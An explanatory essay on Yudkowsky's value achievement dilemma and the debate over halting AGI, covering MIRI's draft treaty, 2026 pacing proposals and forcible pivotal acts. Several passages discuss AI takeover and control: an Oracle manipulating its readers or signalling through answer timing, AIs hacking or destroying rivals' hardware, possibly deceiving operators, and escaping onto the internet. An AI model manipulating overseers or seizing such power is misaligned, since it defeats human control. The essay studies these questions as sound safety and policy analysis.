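# The value achievement dilemma and the case against "just don't build AGI"

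## What the dilemma says and how its test works

The value achievement dilemma is the question of how intelligent life from Earth can reach a good long-run future, with or without artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, framed it around 2015 and wrote it up for Arbital, a website that its founders meant as a successor to Wikipedia. He had earlier co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studied how to make very capable AI systems safe. Arbital never gained a wide readership, and according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), the project ended in 2017. The team behind the discussion forum LessWrong later worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public pages to the forum.

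Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI about as capable as people across all cognitive work. A superintelligence is an AI or other mind that is far more capable than people at all such work. An AI is aligned if running it produces outcomes that its makers or humanity have good reason to want.

In Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma*, Yudkowsky asks how Earth's intelligent life can achieve an acceptable share of its potential value. This question is broader than alignment, where most writing on the subject starts. Alignment is one subproblem, and others include how to make people smarter without driving them insane and what the placeholder word "value" ought to stand for. The broader question leaves room for solutions other than AI, but they have to do for humanity's situation what a capable, aligned AI could do.

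### The argument

In outline, it runs:

1. Intelligent life from Earth has two possible stable states, extinction and superintelligence, and sooner or later it ends up in one of them.
2. A sufficiently advanced mind very probably keeps the goals it has.
3. So once life becomes superintelligent, its future is either very valuable or close to worthless, and it stays that way.

Yudkowsky credits the first premise to himself and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and calls it a suggestion. If people die out, especially if they wreck the ecosphere in the process, new intelligent life probably won't arise on Earth. If they or their machines become superintelligent, the resulting civilization will presumably spread through the universe and last as long as physics permits. On this view, every state between these two outcomes, including the present, is temporary.

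The second premise rests on how an agent would judge a change to its own goals. It can judge only by its current goals, and by those the change usually looks like a loss. In early drafts, which survive in the edit history on LessWrong, the argument's name included "Gandhi", after an example in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill because he does not now want anyone dead. The claim in those drafts was that an advanced agent *will* be stable, which Yudkowsky later softened to "very likely". The argument applies whether or not the goals are good. A superintelligence would keep its goal whether that was human happiness or making paperclips (the stock example of a pointless goal), and in the second case it would make them until it ran out of matter.

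Yudkowsky names three ways the good outcome could fail to happen. Developers might build a misaligned AI that then improves itself very fast, which he thinks is much less likely to happen through malice than through carelessness. Engineered viruses might destroy so much of civilization that the survivors die out before they reach advanced technology. Or several powers armed with nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule, might fight a war that ends all life. The last two could happen without AGI, so a strategy that deals only with AGI leaves part of the dilemma unsolved.

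### The two-part test

Imaginable alternatives to aligned AI exist, Yudkowsky writes, but they must pass a double test. They have to be "genuinely easier or safer than the easiest (pivotal) form" of the alignment problem. And they have to be "game-changers", so that success opens "a clear path to victory". A path to victory is a situation from which it is clear how to reach a good long-run future. Arbital has three events that might lead there:

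- Someone creates a fully aligned AGI that acts on its own judgment. Bostrom's name for this is a Sovereign.
- Someone creates a Task AGI, which carries out limited tasks for its operators and need not share all their values, and which is powerful enough to prevent the creation of hostile AIs.
- People with artificially augmented intelligence appear, and they are both able and motivated to solve the alignment problem.

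Yudkowsky gives these as examples of events that "could potentially" bring about the good outcome, and he does not claim that the list is complete. It does not include global coordination. An earlier wording on LessWrong explicitly left the list open, with "or other possible solutions" after the augmented humans. A later summary lists a Sovereign, a Task AGI and global coordination as the only options that can work, but that claim is not in the original.

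In the third example, augmented researchers would still have to solve alignment, and they might fail. So a strategy can meet Yudkowsky's requirement of a "clear path" with hard work left to do, as long as someone can say what that work is and why the odds have changed.

Because the first part says "easiest", a rival strategy has to beat the least demanding AI that would be enough, which for Yudkowsky is probably Task AGI, rather than a Sovereign, which may be impossibly hard to build. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives the reasons. Such an AI can stop and ask its operators when an order is ambiguous, needs only as much power as the task requires, and finishes each task after a bounded amount of effort. Telling it what counts as curing cancer safely, though difficult, may also be simpler than fully describing everything people value. All this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult"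 to "insanely difficult". The drawback is that the operators face temptation for as long as they use the AI, whereas a Sovereign's makers face it mainly during construction.

Not everyone accepts that the difference in difficulty is so large. One commenter on that page put the chance that a Sovereign is much harder to build at more than 50%. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also wrote for Arbital, doubted that literally asking people for instructions adds much safety. He argued that an AI could predict what they would have said, and that one that had to consult them on every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impractical. If Christiano is right, the easy option that Yudkowsky uses as his baseline is harder or less usable than it looks.

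Either way, the benchmark is low, since a proposal can be very difficult and still be easier than "insanely difficult". Many proposals will pass the first part of the test, but they are more likely to fail the second.

### A machine that only checks theorems

Yudkowsky's example of a proposal that fails the test starts out sensible and becomes steadily safer until nothing useful remains. The full version is a dialogue between Alice and Bob in Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, whose second half exists only as notes.

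Alice wants to build an Oracle, an AI that does nothing except answer questions. Bob replies that its safety depends on how well she can give it that goal and no other. So she seals the computer in a chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link, and runs the AI inside three layers of simulation. Bob thinks that it might still manipulate whoever reads the answers. Alice limits the answers to a few bits, delivered at a fixed time so that the AI cannot send messages by answering early or late. She plans to ask it which of two policies is better for the world. Bob says that if its goals are wrong, any such answer may steer the world towards a hostile AI.

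Alice's last version can only search for proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance, in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms for nearly all of mathematics. A separate verifier reads the proof, outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 otherwise, and then thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work but thinks it is now useless. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She says that the machine could advance mathematics by two centuries. Bob answers that MIRI's field would gain a week or perhaps a month, because the hard part there is thinking up the right theorems. If the machine is allowed to suggest theorems too, it again has a rich channel for influencing the people outside.

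Alice's example has since come true. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Volunteers certified it a day later in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported finding no errors in four checks of his own. This shows that AI can produce the kind of result Alice wanted and that people can verify it without trusting the AI. It isn't evidence that a sealed box would be safe, because Claude is not a sealed box and its proof runs to 17 million lines, whereas Alice allowed one bit. The proof also does nothing to stop anyone from building AGI.

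Bob also argues that an Oracle is not worth having for being 0.01% safer than an AI able to act in the world, or 99.9% as hard to build, if it is much less likely to lead to a good future. One can compare the two by multiplying the chance of building each system safely by the chance that the finished system leads to a good future. With invented figures, an acting AI with a 10% chance of safe construction and an 80% chance of leading to a good future scores 8%. An Oracle with twice the chance of safe construction but only a 5% chance of leading to a good future scores 1%. This calculation leaves out how much harm a failure would do, a point in Alice's favor that Bob never quite answers. Her Oracle is less useful if it works but also much less dangerous if it fails, and people who survive a failure can try something else.

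An older version of the dilemma page, also in the LessWrong history, had another case that fails the test. In it, an AI can invent and deploy nanotechnology, but its makers have forbidden it to model minds of any kind. It could heal the sick and feed the hungry, but it could not shut down other AI projects because it could not tell which of the world's computers belonged to them, and Yudkowsky saw no other path to victory for it. Elsewhere on Arbital, however, he describes a nearly identical machine that passes. Its operators tell it to build a device for scanning human brains and running them at high speed, and they use the device to run fifty researchers ten thousand times faster than life. The researchers would get about 27 years to work on alignment for each day that passed outside.

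The two verdicts differ because someone thought of a use. A proposal fails the second part of the test when no one knows of a plan for using it, so new ideas can reverse the result. Yudkowsky accepts this even for the theorem machine, and says MIRI would make it a high priority if a reader found a use for it that put the world on a direct path to winning.

### Pivotal acts

The first part of the test uses "pivotal" in the sense defined in Arbital's *Pivotal act*, where a pivotal act is one that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". In practice this means an action that secures a good long-run outcome or makes one much more likely. Its counterpart is an existential catastrophe, which makes an equally lasting difference for the worse.

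In older texts, "pivotal" covers both good and bad events, including a misaligned AI taking over the universe. Researchers repeatedly found they lacked a crisp word for the good events alone, and by late 2021 they were using "pivotal" only for those. The definition on Arbital changed to match. The difference matters when reading earlier discussions of how hard pivotal events are to bring about, since destroying the world may well be easier than saving it.

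Yudkowsky calls the definition "guarded", meaning that he deliberately made it narrow because he expects people to stretch it. Suppose a funder worried about human extinction offers grants for AI safety, and a researcher wants to write about robotic lorries and unemployment, a paper he knows he can finish. He can always argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to race each other to build AI. Even if each step is true, the paper is only one small influence among countless others on how friendly nations are to each other. Alice argued in the same way when she said that her machine would advance mathematics in general. The fifty fast researchers are different because they would not exist without the machine.

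By this standard, neither curing cancer nor proving the Riemann Hypothesis is pivotal. Yudkowsky lists a unified world government with strong monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

He explains the standard with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad, and the many other cards are lesser systems such as chess programs and voice assistants. The dealer keeps dealing until he turns up an ace or a card that stops the game. A voice assistant is just another card, and the dealing continues after it, so it is no objection that companies want voice assistants and not AGI.

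Arbital compares several changes to the deck. Dealing 1% slower, or adding or removing a card that is not an ace, is not pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is well worth having, but it is not pivotal either. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, even though the game continues. A joker that permanently keeps all aces from appearing would have an enormous effect, though not necessarily a good one.

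The first of these verdicts follows from simple arithmetic. If a shuffled deck holds *r* red aces and *b* black ones, the chance that the first ace is red is *r*/(*r* + *b*). Neither the number of other cards nor the speed of dealing affects this chance. Slower dealing helps only if somebody uses the extra time to change the aces, and nobody does so in the model as it stands.

The verdict on the single percentage point is harder to defend. If the whole future is at stake, one point is worth more than almost anything else a person could achieve, and forty cards that each add a point would together raise the odds from 50% to 90%. Yudkowsky names no threshold between one point and eighty. He also admits that nobody would need the category if people could put solid numbers on how much each effort helps. He thinks they cannot, and a rough category at least stops them from presenting a tiny or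 imaginary gain as decisive. That makes the category a rule about where to look first, but a poor reason to turn down a real percentage point when nothing better is available.

### Questions to put to a strategy

To apply the test, a reader can start by asking what the world would look like if the strategy succeeded, who could still build AGI, and what the next step would be. If the theorem machine succeeds, more theorems are known, everyone who could build AGI before still can, and no one has been able to name a next step. If a Task AGI that prevents hostile AIs succeeds, rival projects cannot finish, and only its operators, or people they allow, can still build AGI. The next step is to get from there to a good long-run future, and the operators still have to work out how.

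All three questions assume that the strategy succeeds. The first part of the test covers how likely it is to succeed and what happens to everyone if it fails. On both, the strategy has to compare well with the Task AGI.

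## Judging restraint, delay and a global halt

"Just don't build AGI" can mean at least three things. Under unilateral restraint, one company or country decides not to build AGI while everyone else remains free to. Under an agreed delay, several companies or governments slow down together for a while. Under an enforced global halt, governments stop the development of more capable AI everywhere and act against anyone who continues. An objection that defeats one of these proposals may not defeat another.

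### How soon others catch up

The usual argument against restraint is point 4 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Graphics chips, the hardware that most AI runs on, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by weaker and weaker groups using less and less of the world's computing power. If all the powerful developers held back together, humanity would have a later deadline. The deadline would go away only if progress in hardware and software both stopped completely, all over the world.

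In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI governance researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China paused together but made nobody else comply, they estimate the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Catching up means reaching the point where the leaders stopped, and it is unclear how far that point is from superintelligence.

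These figures date from November 2025 and may be out of date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its own successors. A company six months behind may therefore have further to catch up than it did a year earlier, but it can also use its own AI to do so, which means the six-month figure could be too low or too high. Yudkowsky's argument depends only on the gap eventually closing.

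Unilateral restraint therefore has no clear path to victory. Even if it succeeds completely, one careful developer leaves the race and the others continue. It also uses up a lead that the careful developer might have wanted for a pause later, when its models were more dangerous. However, followers learn a lot by copying the leader, so they would slow down somewhat without one. One country's restraint might also persuade others to negotiate, but the strategy to judge would then be the agreement they reach.

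### What extra time is worth

In the card model, dealing more slowly doesn't change which ace comes up first. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year and a 10% chance of turning out well whenever it arrives. Halving the yearly chance of arrival to 5% raises the average wait from 10 years to 20, but the chance of a good outcome is still 10%.

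If alignment research adds one percentage point to that chance every year, the overall chance is about 20% with an average wait of 10 years and about 30% with an average wait of 20 years. The ten-point gain from the longer wait comes entirely from the research.

Waiting is also risky, because an engineered virus or a war could end human life in the meantime. If the chance of that is 1% a year, the same delay raises the overall chance of a good outcome only from about 18% to about 22%, roughly half the gain it would bring without that risk. If the research achieves nothing, the delay does slight harm.

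Anyone who proposes a delay therefore has to explain what people would do with it. Amodei raises this objection to the 2023 calls for a pause. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers far more, and that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

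### How MIRI's draft treaty would work

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would meet Yudkowsky's condition by stopping progress in both hardware and software. The US and China would lead it through an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. A technical body under the council would track chips and check compliance.

The draft measures the training of AI models in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need permission and inspectors monitor the training. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. This ceiling is low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models.

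To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to know where the world's AI chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would have to move to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university lab. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but only half that in practice, so 16 would need around four years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations. Intelligence agencies would search for hidden clusters by following supply chains, power consumption and tips from whistleblowers. New chips are easier to trace, because Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs.

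A limit on chips would not work for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as algorithms improve, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. If inspectors began by monitoring clusters of 16 chips, they would have to monitor clusters of about five after one year to catch the same abilities, and about 0.2 of a chip (16/3⁴) after four. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so by then inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

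The draft therefore also restricts research. Signatories could forbid work on making general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on more efficient AI chips, and on ways to spread training across scattered machines. Work on narrow systems, such as those for medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, few enough for inspectors to interview. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep the threshold from shrinking.

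If a country or group tries to build superintelligence anyway, the signatories would start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, they could carry out targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities, but they would have to end the attacks once the work there stopped. A signatory could leave with 12 months' notice, and the others could use that time to ensure it kept no means of building superintelligence.

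The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for ending it open but suggest several: alignment researchers would have a years-long record of solving problems in their field, experts would agree that alignment methods work on superintelligence, and governments would have strong controls on misuse. An internationally monitored project would then develop AI cautiously.

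### Whether a halt passes the test

Unlike the theorem machine, this treaty comes with a plan for what happens next. If it works, nobody can build superintelligence for the time being, researchers work on alignment without a deadline, and the monitored project eventually uses what they learn. This path is about as clear as the one in Arbital's example of augmented humans, who would also still have to solve alignment. A halt that nobody ever lifted would prevent the good outcomes of superintelligence as well as the bad ones.

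Yudkowsky thinks that people have limited time and must also get a dangerous system right on the first try, and that either difficulty alone would threaten humanity. A halt would address only the shortage of time. Experts would still have to agree that their methods work on a superintelligence before anyone had one to test them on. They might never agree, or they might agree and be wrong.

The usefulness of a halt also depends on when it starts, because researchers could study only the models that existed by then. If Amodei is right about the models of 2023, a halt that year would have given researchers a lot of time but little they could do with it, and a later halt would be more useful. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when models will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they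 train new ones, which takes more invasive measures.

The difficulty of a halt is hard to compare with that of building a Task AGI, because a halt is mainly a political problem and a Task AGI is mainly a technical one. Scher and colleagues believed that their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but that governments lacked the will. A halt is clearly safer, because if a treaty collapses, most people are probably alive and back in the race, whereas a Task AGI that goes wrong could kill everyone.

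The treaty's collapse could still be dangerous because the draft leaves existing chips in place, so a country that broke the treaty might reach superintelligence before others could stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. MIRI's team chose the milder version so that people could keep using today's AI. Attacks on a defiant country's data centers could also start a war, and an authoritarian government could abuse the powers to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that last risk because they think the alternative, an aligned superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people, is worse.

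MIRI's founder once treated worldwide monitoring as a thought experiment rather than a proposal. In *Coordinative AI development hypothetical*, Yudkowsky and alexei (2015) ask the reader to suppose that an effective world government monitors every computer, or that rogue projects are no problem for some other "imaginary reason", and then consider what the safest possible research program would look like. The answer would show where real developers were taking shortcuts for lack of time, and might reveal safer methods that they could still use.

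By May 2025, MIRI's governance team was recommending a version of that world. MIRI's *Summary* of its work describes four scenarios and prefers Off Switch and Halt, in which countries first build the means to stop AI development and then probably use them. In the US National Project scenario, the US races to superintelligence and tries to control everyone else's AI. MIRI expects the AI to end up in power even if the US wins the race. In the Light-Touch scenario, governments mostly leave companies alone, and nothing prevents a loss of control. The fourth scenario, which MIRI also rejects, is a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects.

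The halt proposed in 2025 would require less than the world government discussed in 2015. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, and as long as that remains true, inspectors can ignore most of the world's computers. MIRI's ranking also depends on how little it expects from alignment research in the near future. Because the test compares options, someone who thinks developers can probably align their AI in time could agree about how the treaty would work and still reject the treaty.

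### Whether coordination is as hard as people think

Katja Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why coordinating a pause is supposed to be hard. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge danger, and all are building it. She doubts that anything would stop these four if they talked and decided to pause together. She thinks they could win over the other people they needed and work out how to check on each other. China's leader would also have to agree, but she asks whether he really can't be persuaded by reason or incentives, or whether nobody has seriously tried.

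Her questions show how vague the usual appeal to an "arms race" is. They also assume that the four want to pause, and at least one doesn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they can't. Better coordination would therefore not be enough to make him pause, because he disagrees about the danger. He also notes in his earlier essay that some useful agreements between companies are legally difficult without government support. Even if the four did agree, Yudkowsky's point would still apply to everyone outside the agreement.

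The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a more detailed case in Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* He accepts that no one in a race feels able to stop alone. He sees only four ways for the race to end: an agreement or outside force stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the sides destroy each other's ability to race, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks every ending except the first would probably be a disaster.

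In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes an agreement to cap the computing that goes into AI, starting at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling. He argues that governments could verify the cap with the cooperation of the handful of large companies that make the chips. Chips can carry security features that report their location, restrict which other chips they connect to, or shut them down when a license runs out. Scher and colleagues are less hopeful, because owners could refuse to install updates on chips they already have, and inspectors cannot be sure what a chip is doing if they don't know where it is. Aguirre also expects the caps to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve. He wants them to give people time to learn more before deciding whether to build a controllable AGI.

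Past arms treaties partly support both sides. In 1963 the US, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and the Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975. But the three countries went on testing underground, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons program after joining the convention. A halt to AI would also require countries to give up a profitable industry, which neither treaty did. Rivals can evidently agree to restrain themselves, but a treaty on superintelligence would fail if a member cheated on the scale the Soviet Union did.

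### The proposals of 2026

In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison 2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers want these tools in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary. They are asking for something like MIRI's off switch, without committing anyone to use it. Building the tools could take years, so having them ready would make a delay or a halt quicker to arrange, but they would not stop anyone from building AGI until someone decided to use them.

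Amodei went further in November, when he outlined a law with five elements, including outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. He wants companies to keep training models but to take longer to make them safe. Under the speed limit, as *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) describes it, a company that trained a new leading model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it for its own AI research. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

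Gould and Bostock put these waits into a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days, whereas Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. The delays are short because researchers keep working during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If alignment research added one point a year to the chance of a good outcome, as in the earlier illustration, 126 days would add about a third of a point. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85, when the driver ought to stop.

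The wait also gives testers a chance to find something wrong with a model before it helps to build the next one, and a single such discovery could matter more than the delay itself. The US could adopt a delay of 126 days without China and not lose its lead, if that lead is still about six months. A delay of a year or two would be longer than the lead, so Amodei needs China to slow down as well. He proposes to seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping American export controls on chips.

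In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for AI safety (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). MIRI's plan for reaching its treaty in stages includes a step much like this, in which senior officials open secure lines of communication. In later steps, the countries notify each other of large training runs and then negotiate limits that each can verify.

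At their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they still agreed on "minimum guardrails", though the US had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders also wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This commitment may prevent some accidents, but it doesn't limit the size of the models either country can train.

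## Judging pivotal acts

If governments don't stop every dangerous AI project, someone else would have to. Yudkowsky proposes that whoever first builds an AGI they can safely direct should use it to stop the rest. Arbital's definition of a pivotal act is broader, but most of the dispute is about acts of this kind.

### Why a weak AI is not enough

Points 5 to 7 of *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, give the reasoning:

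1. A developer can build an AI so weak that it is harmless, but other developers carry on, and one of them later builds something stronger.
2. So a developer with an AGI has to use it to stop them, while few others have one.
3. The others will resist, and they are about as capable as the first developer. If people could stop them by ordinary means, they could do it today without waiting for AI.
4. The AI therefore has to work out and do things that people can't.
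5. An AI that can do this is no longer weak enough to be harmless.

Yudkowsky concludes that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop everyone else. A sponge is very safe, he writes, but building one doesn't prevent Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later. He compares an AI carrying out a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which melts down unless people actively maintain its safety.

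Developers also can't train an AI for such a task in the usual way, by letting it fail many times where failure does little harm, because people would notice repeated failed attempts to shut down the world's AI projects. The AI has to behave well in a situation far more dangerous than its training. Yudkowsky sets a low standard for behaving well, though, and would accept an AGI that did the job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

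The easiest claim to dispute is that people would already have stopped other AI developers if they could. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce a halt but lack the will. If so, an AI that changed enough minds might bring about a halt, and so might frightening evidence of what AI can do. Yudkowsky dismisses this. He says an AI that posted scientifically literate arguments on Twitter would be "cool", but Facebook's lab would carry on. That is a forecast about politics, so someone could accept everything he says about AI and still doubt it.

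An AI can also outdo people at one kind of work without being very dangerous. One example is the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude. But a proof doesn't stop rival projects, and Yudkowsky challenges people to name a safe ability that would. He says people have looked for one and failed. Finding one would refute him, just as finding a good use for the theorem machine would rescue that proposal.

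### Burning chips and uploading researchers

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs" (graphics chips). He says he doesn't advocate it, because tiny machines would have to hunt down every chip in a very complicated world, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He uses the example as a mild overestimate of the power an AI would need to stop everyone else. He also says that all the acts he knows of are politically unmentionable, so he picked one he could honestly disown.

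Yudkowsky uses the example to screen alignment proposals. He asks how a proposal would help to align a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. Usually, he says, either the system couldn't do anything that powerful or the proposal wouldn't make it easy to align.

Arbital's example of uploading fifty researchers, by contrast, leaves every rival project running and relies on the researchers to finish first. At 10,000 times normal speed, they would have about 5,000 years to work before a rival six months behind caught up. The AI would also only have to scan and simulate brains, whereas a chip-burning AI would have to act all over the world. Yudkowsky advises developers to choose the act that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if another plan involves fewer risky-looking steps.

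The uploading plan has its own difficulties. An AI that understands brains well enough to copy them may have to be quite general, and computers able to run fifty people at that speed could probably also run an AI smarter than people. The researchers would also have to do most of their work by pure thought, because an experiment that took a day in the outside world would take 27 years from their point of view.

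### Critch's objection

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) against plans for an AI lab to forcibly shut down all other AGI projects by hacking them, wrecking their hardware, running mass media campaigns against them or threatening them. Uploading researchers would not count as such a plan. Critch had heard dozens of people argue for a forcible shutdown, and at least a dozen of them were serious.

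The argument has three steps. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

Critch accepts the first two steps but would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". He rejects the conclusion because the group need not do the stopping itself. Before a lab has AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and the outsiders can help bring in regulation.

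He also expects the intention alone to cause harm. A lab with such a plan needs staff who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, so other institutions won't want to work with it. As the lab grows, its own people start to suspect newcomers who disagree. Staff who leave tell rival labs about the plan, and those labs begin to fear for their property and even their physical safety. If the lab gets a powerful AI, the lab will feel pressure to use it before anyone can interfere.

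A small model shows how such a plan could speed up a race. Suppose that two equally capable labs can each race or hold back, and that each lab that races adds an independent chance *p* of a catastrophe worth −1 to both. If they avoid catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets *b*. When one lab is already racing, the other does better by racing too if

1 − *p* > (1 + *b*) / (1 + (1 + *b*)/2).

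If losing is still fairly good, with *b* = 0.5, the second lab races only when *p* is below about 14%. If the winner plans to shut the loser down and *b* falls to 0, the second lab races at any risk up to 33%. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect supports Critch, because a lab will take more risk to win when losing is worse.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, for instance when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one. Devices that fry electronics with an electromagnetic pulse would do less damage than explosives. But he objects to AGI labs planning to build these tools. An AI that carried out or even designed an attack on other people's property might be deceiving its operators, and the plan would frighten rivals long before anyone carried it out.

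### Whether outsiders would act

The main reply to Critch is that outsiders may not listen. One commenter on his essay wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. On this view, people who favor pivotal acts have considered regulation but are much more pessimistic than Critch is about persuading global institutions. Telling these people that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if nobody can get the United Nations to take it seriously.

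Other critics pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Scientists had demonstrated alarming results and people had proposed rules, yet the world had not banned the research. A ban there should be easier than one on AI, because everyone knows what a plague is and the research earns little money. Yudkowsky told Critch that Critch's emergency shutdown tools sounded obviously impossible in real life and suggested that he get gain-of-function research banned first. If Critch's approach worked, Yudkowsky said, he would change how he talked about pivotal acts.

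One critic estimated that aiming for a unilateral act made success more likely by several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for how others would react. Critch answered that people who reason this way consider the effects of the act but forget that intending it has effects beforehand. Neither side gave figures to support its view. Another commenter suggested treating technical and political ability as substitutes. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and someone who already ruled the world would need no AI, but any realistic plan needs some of both abilities.

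Under one compromise, nobody would found a lab in order to carry out a pivotal act, but a well-meaning group that found itself able to carry one out would go ahead. This might avoid some of the early fear and distrust, but the group might still act too soon, with an AI it wrongly believes is aligned.

### What happens the day after

If a lab burned every GPU, every government would regard it as an enemy, and the factories could make more chips. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argues that the race "would just restart the day after". Dai, who has argued since 2004 against MIRI's plans to build AI, adds that Yudkowsky had a different act in mind, which he kept secret, and that it probably has similar problems.

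Restarting would take longer if the lab destroyed the factories too, perhaps a decade or more based on MIRI's estimate for rebuilding them. But to survive that long, the lab would need an AI that could hold off the world's armies, and probably also take over governments or persuade them to go along. Defenders reply that a pivotal act need not provoke anyone. They suggest AI-written propaganda, or machines that are very hard to eradicate and do little except destroy GPUs. They don't present these as realistic plans, though, and engineers might design chips that the machines failed to recognize.

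This objection affects Arbital's two-part test because the test's benchmark is a Task AGI. If the Task AGI also has to defeat armies and run the world afterwards, it may not be much easier to align than a Sovereign. It would then be much harder to build than it seemed, and a treaty would look better by comparison.

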